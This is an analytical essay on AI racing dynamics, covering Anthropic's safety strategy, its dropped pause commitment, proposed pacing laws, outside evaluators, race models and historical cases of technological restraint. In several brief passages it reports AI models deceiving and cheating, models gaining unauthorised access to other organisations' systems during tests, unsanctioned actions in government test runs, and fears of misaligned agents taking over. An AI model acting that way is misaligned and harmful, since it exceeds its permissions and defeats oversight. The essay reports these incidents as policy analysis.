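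Anthropic hopes to influence rivals partly by publishing safety methods they can use, and to influence lawmakers by publishing detailed analyses of the risks. Amodei says recruitment also influences rivals. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This could work even on a rival that doesn't care about safety, since it still wants to hire good engineers. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

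The story is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because Amodei doesn't name a practice or a company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, likes the idea but sees that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its values, which may give rivals a false impression of how much those values matter to recruits.

Amodei admits that although Anthropic can do more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, its lead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent when Anthropic is not in the lead. That weakens the case for being first, because a company a few months behind the leader could keep much of its influence while putting less pressure on everyone else. Amodei answers that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, and that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for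 the sake of its mission.

### The dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known safety practice was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It wanted its approach to be "exportable", so that other companies could adopt it.

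Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause dangerous AI development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, in the company's view, some commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because a company that stops alone falls behind, which Anthropic thinks would be bad for safety. Anthropic now presents some safeguards, including a demanding standard of protection against theft, as recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

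Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk, some of which outsiders review. In October 2026, it announced that it had met one goal nearly three months early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes how the company built an automated system to find ways around its filters against biological and chemical weapons, and compared the results with those of the outsiders it pays to look for such flaws. This work is useful, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

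Competition had weakened a safety practice at Anthropic, which had hoped to use competition to strengthen such practices. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every laboratory's promises worthless. Anthropic's defence follows from its theory, since a company that stops alone loses the position from which it hopes to influence others. But the same reasoning would justify continuing at any later point, as long as a rival was close behind.

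Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade him. The old policy at least tied the decision to tests and safeguards chosen in advance.

### The call for pacing

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked lawmakers for transparency. It supported laws in California and New York, and later one in Illinois, that require frontier developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026, Amodei was calling for binding rules modelled on aviation regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Independent experts would test the most powerful models, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk.

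In September Amodei went further and said that the industry had to slow down. AI employees had campaigned for this in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and his essay of 12 September adopts the phrase and links to the letter. One of his reasons was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face intrusion had also alarmed him, and he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents that was equally misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet.

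Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when campaigners first proposed a pause, because models then were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's.
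2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI may advance, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that they comply.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Amodei published the second essay, in which he asks Congress for a law based on five principles. The table compares his proposals, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports them, with what Anthropic says it already does.

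| Principle | Proposed law | Anthropic's voluntary version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and report serious incidents | Assessments before more powerful training runs |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release | Testing with METR and with British and American government bodies |
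| Embedded evaluators | All frontier companies must admit them | Six METR staff since October |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Regulators block models above set levels of capability unless safety has improved to match | Next model's training delayed by at least six weeks |

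The most original proposal is the speed limit, a compulsory wait before a model can be used to develop its successor. The wait would interrupt recursive self-improvement and give people time to study the model, which researchers could still use for safety work. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction in check. He accepts AI assistance in research but opposes full recursive self-improvement, in which a model would build its successor with no human involvement.

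Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, but it wants the law to impose one of 60 to 90 days. The difference matters because its models now arrive so quickly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it finished training three internal models between July and October. If each counted as a large enough advance, the longer wait would often keep researchers a model or two behind the newest, while the shorter one would only delay their use of it by two weeks.

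The last principle would be hard to apply because a regulator asked to block a training run would have to judge a model that did not yet exist. This difficulty led MIRI to propose limits on computation instead. Amodei prefers thresholds for capability but proposes no values for them.

### What Anthropic has slowed

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company will use the time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, where dozens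 have already moved.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is large as a share of that lead, but less so compared with how much Anthropic's own progress has sped up. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that speed, Anthropic could make no progress for six weeks of a year and still make about 1.7 times as much progress as it used to in a full year. Its research is also continuing through smaller experiments, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

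Anthropic had also partly disclosed the delay before Amodei presented it as an example of pacing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, notes that Anthropic told investors in late October that it had postponed training a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights. The delay was still real, but Anthropic had earlier described it as a security measure.

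### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to find problems that outsiders miss when they test only finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also come from how a company uses and monitors a model internally, long before the public sees it. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

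On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. The company can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and some details of how its models work, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

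In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a political scientist who studies the technology industry, doubts that voluntary supervision can work. He points out that bank supervisors get their power from the law. He also argues that an evaluator who does similar work to Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. He expects the relationship between evaluators and the company to resemble the one between Arthur Andersen and Enron, whose accounts Andersen approved before Enron collapsed.

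Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) partly answers this by saying that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. That addresses who pays them now, but not who might hire them later. Amodei has since accepted Karpf's main point by proposing a law that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. Until that law passes, Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

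METR's work in November gives some idea of what outside scrutiny can achieve. In a separate investigation that began before the embedded arrangement, it spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. METR published these findings two weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale, so it does not seem to have been trying to please the company.

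Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. We cannot tell whether METR's findings influenced that decision. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that an earlier filing had warned that Anthropic might soon meet the threshold, and that the company based its decision on the models it expected to build rather than on current ones. The original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it reached a new level without the required safeguards, but version 3.0 does not.

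Readers also have to take much of METR's case on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but his explanation exposes a difficulty for the race to the top, because Anthropic wants to share what it learns about risk and some of that would also speed up its rivals.

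### Have rivals followed Anthropic's example?

The clearest recent case is OpenAI's response to the September essay. Within days, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let in independent evaluators too, according to Alberto, author of the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. A direct rival had copied a specific practice, much as Amodei's theory predicts. But OpenAI was already under heavy pressure to accept more scrutiny after the Hugging Face intrusion, so Anthropic's example was not the only reason for the promise.

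An earlier case is Anthropic's scaling policy, published in September 2023. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's example was again not the only pressure on them, since the British government had asked developers to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Imitation also has limits, as OpenAI showed in 2025 when it gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Similar reasoning later led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

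Outside auditing spread further through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking. Each also agreed to have an internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator check the monitoring, and a board committee oversee the whole system.

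The accord is voluntary and does not require employee-like access or slower development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also lets each company choose its auditor and testing method. More companies have accepted outside assessment, but it is therefore weaker than Anthropic's. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to pace AI. Amodei's second step could face the same legal problem.

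The practices that have spread are those less likely to slow a company down. A company can publish a framework or admit auditors without falling behind its competitors, whereas keeping its promise to pause could have put Anthropic behind. The day before Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models. Amodei now says that voluntary action is not enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

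### Does Anthropic make the race faster?

Critics say Anthropic contributes to the race it cites as its reason for building AI, because rivals have to respond whenever it releases a better model. Freedom Bunker notes that ten days after the September essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled a new model minutes later. In November, Anthropic released two more Claude models, its most powerful yet. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told CNBC.

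Any developer can also make the argument for building carefully. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 to develop AI safely for the benefit of humanity, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to do this better. Musk started xAI within months of calling for a pause. Each could claim that the field would be in worse hands without them, and each added a competitor. Saunders's *Principles for the AGI Race* recommends principles that would limit the damage if a developer is wrong, and help it recognise when racing to build a dangerous technology first is a "hubristic self-delusion". Anthropic's original pause rule was a principle of this kind.

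Anthropic's defenders can reply that without Anthropic, its researchers and investors would have gone to less careful companies, so the race might have been just as fast. This can't be tested, but the reply was stronger when Anthropic was a small company following OpenAI. METR's findings show that Anthropic is now ahead and accelerating, with models that its rivals do not have.

### Who gains from the rules

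Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but says all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, since the government would make its rivals adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic went on to raise $81.3 billion in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced the training delay. Investors therefore did not see his caution as a serious threat to profits.

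A law can benefit the company that proposes it and still be a good law. The speed limit would also not obviously favour Anthropic, because a compulsory wait most hurts the developer whose models contribute most to its research. But a leader may welcome a rule that makes it harder for others to catch up. The California and New York laws apply their heaviest duties only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether this spares smaller companies the burden.

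Anthropic is better judged by its lobbying than by its motives. In his November essay, Amodei, its chief executive, says that a federal law should set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further. But Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that a draft bill from Anthropic that came to light in October would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says that the company lobbies for minimal oversight regardless of what Amodei writes. If Congress takes up the essay's proposals, Anthropic will have to show whether it supports letting states go further or overriding their laws.

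### Is the standard high enough?

Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's programme but thinks that Anthropic's idea of best practice is "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, Anthropic may persuade its rivals to adopt practices that will not protect anyone, while also encouraging them to hurry. He also worries that companies could meet a legal duty to report risks without being candid. Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept its scaling policy as a separate document.

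Anthropic's models have misbehaved as well. The company disclosed to investors that four of them gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Freedom Bunker also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Amodei acknowledges incidents at Anthropic and treats them as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. Admitting failures is part of the race to the top, but these failures count against the idea that the most safety-conscious developer already knows how to build safely.

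How much this matters depends on whether better engineering can solve the problem. Amodei thinks it can make the risks very small. If MIRI is right that present methods cannot control a superintelligence, a careful company would cause the same disaster as a careless one, perhaps sooner. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI for similar reasons, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

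Amodei rejects a halt because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI's benefits would be great, and he believes safe development is possible. An agreement that bound every country would remove the first reason but leave the other two. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a halt under such an agreement, but the November essay contains no answer.

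## Whether one society's restraint changes what others do

Companies and countries justify building powerful AI in large part by claiming that someone else will build it anyway. Mechanize, an American start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, titled a post "The future of AI is already written". In *Technocalvinism*, Drago takes the post to mean that people who cannot stop the trend might as well join it. He objects that they can still choose which technologies to develop first.

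Even if the claim is true, it may be a poor reason for a particular country to take part. A new competitor might build a safer system than its rivals would have, but it might also make them hurry.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a careful country is deciding whether to build powerful AI. If it abstains, there is a 90% chance that others build it anyway, and their system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it builds, its system has a 10% chance of causing one, but the country has only a 30% chance of finishing first. Otherwise, its rivals finish first with their more dangerous system.

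| What the country does | Calculation | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 0.9 × 0.20 | 18% |
| Builds, and rivals are as careful as before | (0.3 × 0.10) + (0.7 × 0.20) | 17% |
| Builds, and rivals hurry, raising their risk to 22% | (0.3 × 0.10) + (0.7 × 0.22) | 18.4% |

If rivals don't react, building is slightly safer than abstaining. The two options are equally safe when the rival risk is about 21.4%, so a little extra haste by rivals cancels the benefit of building a system that is half as dangerous.

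The other assumptions matter as much. Even if nobody hurries, the country's entry reduces the total risk only if it finishes first at least 20% of the time, because entering gives up the 10% chance that nobody builds. Abstaining might also make the rivals less likely to build. If it lowered the chance that they build from 90% to 80%, the total risk would be 16%, lower than in any row of the table.

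Every competitor can make this calculation with itself as the careful one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a version of this problem the Saviour's Trap, in which a developer that has invested more in safety sees an extra reward in being first. If five developers each believe that their own system is half as dangerous as the others, all five will build, and at least some of them will be wrong.

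The sum leaves out the benefits of AI. A country that expects AI to cure major diseases might accept an extra percentage point of risk to get it sooner, and would count the 10% chance that nobody builds it as a loss. The sum also leaves out who ends up with power, since every outcome short of catastrophe counts as equally good in the table. A democracy might prefer an 18.4% risk of catastrophe with some chance of winning to an 18% risk where only an authoritarian government could win. That is a reason to build even when building makes a catastrophe more likely, and people who favor building for this reason should say so rather than claim that their entry makes the world safer.

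### A model in which safety costs speed

The example assumes that a new competitor makes the others less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman tried to work out when this would happen.

Their model gives each team a random level of capability, between zero and some maximum. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Only the winner's safety level then affects the outcome. If the winner chose a level of 0.7, its AI succeeds 70% of the time and causes a disaster the other 30%.

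A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values another team's success depends on what the paper calls enmity. An enmity of 0 means the team does not care who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but any win is more likely to end in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, every team chooses a safety level of *μ* / (*e* × *n*), where *μ* is the maximum capability, *e* is the enmity and *n* is the number of teams. If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. If it is less than 1, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity halves every team's safety level.

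If a team knows only its own capability, the weaker it is, the more risks it takes, because it has less chance of winning otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity between the teams. The leader can take full precautions when it is well ahead, but has to cut them when a rival is close.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with a maximum capability of 1.5. Dropping all precautions is worth one point, so it can make up for most differences in capability but not the largest.

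| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

The percentages are chances of disaster, and they are high because the teams in this race gain so much by taking risks. These chances would fall in every row if skill mattered more.

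In the model, more teams and more hostility both raise the risk. The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. In the two rows with less hostility, it is lower when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own.

Extra teams can also reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, a reckless team can win only if every team is weak, which is unlikely with many teams if capability varies widely. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five.

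The model supports the worry in the worked example, but it doesn't settle whether a country should enter the race. Somebody always builds AI in the model, so it cannot show what abstaining would achieve. It also assumes that more safety always means slower development. A company might make its rivals safer without slowing anybody by publishing a safety method that takes little effort to adopt, which is what Anthropic hopes to do.

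The result about knowledge is harder to apply. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to the case where teams are ignorant, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now compare their models on public tests within days of a release, although rivals may not learn about internal models until much later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this delay in a formal model where all the competitors face a common risk of disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, and conjectures that they would find it easier to keep if they were unsure who was ahead.

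In the model's safest case, teams do not know even their own capability. No developer can achieve that by hiding its results from others, so the model does not show that secrecy makes a race safe. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent the trust needed for an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Inspectors would give rivals some of the information that increases the danger in the model, but without inspectors neither side could check that the other had stopped.

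### When a rival's project is a reason to build

Many economists and strategists describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building it, no matter what the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes this by defining each country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone to improve safety becomes less secure. This conclusion follows directly from the definition, which leaves out the risk that AI escapes control. The paper justifies the omission on the grounds that governments treat defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a later one.

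Including that risk can change the game. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, compares three simple games in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In each game, a player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other if both survive. If AI destroys everything, both players lose ten. The table shows what one player gains or loses.

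| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | Both build | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (an arms race) | −1 | +9 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| Certain | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

In the arms race, a player should always build. If destruction is certain, it should never build, even when its rival does, because building only adds to its losses. If the chance of destruction is 50%, it should do what its rival does. When the rival holds back, building loses one unit on average, so the player should also hold back. When the rival builds, the player loses six units by building and ten by holding back.

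With these payoffs, copying is the best policy when the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Below 45% the game is an arms race. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and that the loss from human extinction is more than ten times the cost of research. If that loss were 100 units instead of ten, building alone would stop being worthwhile at about an 8% chance of destruction, and copying would be best from there up to 90%.

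Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher surveyed saw a 5–10% chance of AI causing human extinction, which is near that lower limit. Two governments that accepted this estimate might therefore be playing different games, depending on how much worse they think extinction is than losing to the other.

In the middle range, a country's restraint affects its rival if the rival believes in it. Each side would rather hold back if it is assured that the other will too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would still be tempted to cheat. Without that assurance both will build, though both would have preferred that nobody did. Grace's games also assume that a second builder adds nothing to the danger. If a second builder makes the first one hurry, as Armstrong and colleagues predict, joining in is worth less than it is in these games.

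Grace also tries a more detailed model in which a country divides its effort between safety and speed. In one case, she sets the chance that misaligned AI causes doom at only 7% and assumes that the rival ignores safety but that half of the country's safety work carries over to it. The country still does best by putting all its effort into safety, because it gives up its chance of winning but makes the likely winner much safer. This result depends on the rival using the safety work, and people who say they must race often doubt that it would.

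They also reply that who wins matters even if the chance of survival is small, since the winner might make its values permanent. Grace questions whether foreign values are much worse than one's own, and suspects that any group of humans with access to such intelligence would have a similar chance of creating a good future. This will not reassure people who fear an authoritarian victory. But to avoid that victory, they would be accepting a greater risk to everyone, including countries that have not agreed to it.

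### Technologies that people have held back

Grace and Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance and law, have both looked for cases where people had strong reasons to develop a technology but did not. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

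Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because the weapons that states built are well known, while many they abandoned appear only in footnotes or left no public record. Later generations may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and credit restraint when a technology also had practical drawbacks. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol engines, but batteries were also heavy and stored little energy. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas acknowledges that the motives are often hard to separate, and says that concern about risk, treaties or public opinion was decisive in only a few cases. Four of the best-known examples of restraint had very different causes.

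### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. Scientists observed the moratorium until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules. The rules required stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous and prohibited a few. The following year the American government made similar rules a condition of its research grants, and it later relaxed them as the work proved safer than feared.

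The biologists paused a few kinds of experiment for about seven months and slowed others. They did not stop genetic engineering, and in 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by modified bacteria. Asilomar is therefore a better precedent for slowing a technology than for halting it.

The earlier pause worked because a small academic community could agree on rules, and because most of its members needed public grants and had nothing to sell yet. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of similar length, but AI laboratories carried on. They had private money, products on the market and competitors who might overtake them.

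### Human cloning

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and some commentators quickly decided that human clones would follow. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that from then until 2002 the technology magazine *WIRED* regularly told readers that human cloning was the future and that they should get used to it. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued in the magazine that fear of clones was a form of racism.

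Nearly three decades later, nobody has credibly shown that they cloned a child. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, while the United States has no federal law specifically against it. In 2005 the United Nations called on governments to prohibit it in a nonbinding declaration. The restraint came mostly from separate national laws and from widespread disgust, which would have ended the careers of most scientists who tried.

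Restraint on human cloning is good evidence against the claim that a technology must arrive because it is possible, but weaker evidence about competition. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a country that cloned people would gain no obvious advantage over its neighbours for decades, if ever. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from each new model within weeks, and armies can use it soon afterwards.

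### Germline editing

Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists in China and elsewhere condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Many countries forbid pregnancies with edited embryos, though some allow laboratory research on them.

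Grace finds it notable that so few people pursue human genetic modification in any country, even though governments have no agreement to coordinate their policies. The case of He Jiankui is especially relevant to claims that China will always exploit Western caution. His work gave China a world first in a field with obvious commercial potential, and the Chinese government punished him for it.

However, the punishment came after the children were born. Society can survive an occasional violation of this norm because the harm falls on a few people. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* warns that this may not be true of AI. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, but a single sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everybody. If so, rules that work as well as those on germline editing would not be enough.

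### Nuclear weapons

According to Maas, states have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine countries have the bomb today. Governments gave up for reasons including cost, the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its inspections, and pressure from allies. The United States, for example, pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which it was helping to protect, to end their programmes.

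Nuclear weapons and frontier AI both need scarce materials and large facilities that other states can find. The MIRI draft treaty depends on this similarity. But a bomb earns its owner no money, whereas an AI data centre can pay for itself by selling services to civilians. AI software is also easier to copy than enriched uranium, and older chips can do useful work.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did far less to restrain countries that already had the bomb than those that didn't. The combined American and Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s, more than 15 years after both governments signed the treaty. The nuclear record suggests that middle powers can decide not to build frontier AI, especially if someone offers them protection or access in return. It gives much less reason to expect that the United States and China would hold back.

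### How far the history applies to AI

According to Maas, states have abandoned technologies more readily when development took a long time and produced nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled the whole project, or when the public disliked the technology. In 2022, he found these conditions weak or absent for AI. Public hostility to AI has grown since then, as this year's votes against data centres show, but profits from AI have grown too.

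AI Impacts looked in more detail at three valuable technologies that people have restricted: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. It estimates that geoengineering could prevent $1–10 trillion of damage a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, yet opposition from scientists and campaigners prevented even small experiments. One reason is that regulators get the blame when something they approved goes wrong, but little credit when it goes well.

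The group's main doubt is about who would have received the benefits. No company can charge the whole world for a cooler climate, and a vaccine maker may not profit much from saving lives a month earlier. The sums given up look enormous, but they may not have tempted any single actor. Investors in AI, by contrast, expect to collect much of the gain themselves. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* similarly argues that regulators will find it harder to win political support for strict rules on AI than on nuclear power, because a developer can train and sell an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later.

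Norms can also weaken quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. And norms often fail to spread from one country to another. Italy's ban on nuclear power, for example, has not stopped France from depending on it.

Accidents may matter more than arguments. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Chernobyl and Fukushima, and AI Impacts thinks such events shape public opinion for decades, though not always sensibly. The Hugging Face intrusion had some of this effect on AI companies, helping to persuade Amodei to call for pacing.

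Another objection is that a delay might make AI more dangerous later. If chips keep improving while developers hold back, the first company to resume could advance very suddenly, leaving others little time to adapt. This is a serious problem for a pause that covers only training. The MIRI draft tries to avoid it by also restricting chips and research. Grace accepts that safety work may be more productive with advanced systems to study, but thinks even a couple of years of delay would be valuable, because researchers could use the time and politics might change. She tentatively favours slowing AI, and mainly objects to people who dismiss the idea without thinking it through.

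### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Neither of the two governments with the most power to slow AI has agreed to do so since Amodei called for pacing. President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington two weeks after Amodei's September essay. As Xi returned home, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was at least a year ahead, and that he did not want to share American technology.

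In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is well ahead can use its lead to take more precautions. Some supporters of American export controls similarly argue that keeping chips from China gives the United States more time to work on safety. This works only if the leader uses the time for safety, and Trump treated the lead as a reason to keep going.

China responded more warmly but was no more specific about slowing down. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called dialogue with Washington an important route to global governance of AI and asked for the United Nations to have the central role. In its accounts of the meetings, Beijing mentions managing risks but announces no limit on Chinese development. India, which is further from the AI frontier, refused to pause its own research.

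The two governments did agree at the September summit to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for the technology. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but it continues to use the term "artificial intelligence." Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

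A warning channel would be useful in an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, especially if the victim were in the other country and suspected a deliberate attack. But the governments would first have to know about the incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each would need to make its companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and employ technical staff to handle the messages. Triolo adds that whether the channel survived a crisis would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

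Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. It is unclear whether the talks planned for that month took place. If the dialogue goes ahead, it will resemble an early step in MIRI's gradual route to a halt, but its published agenda does not include limits on training.

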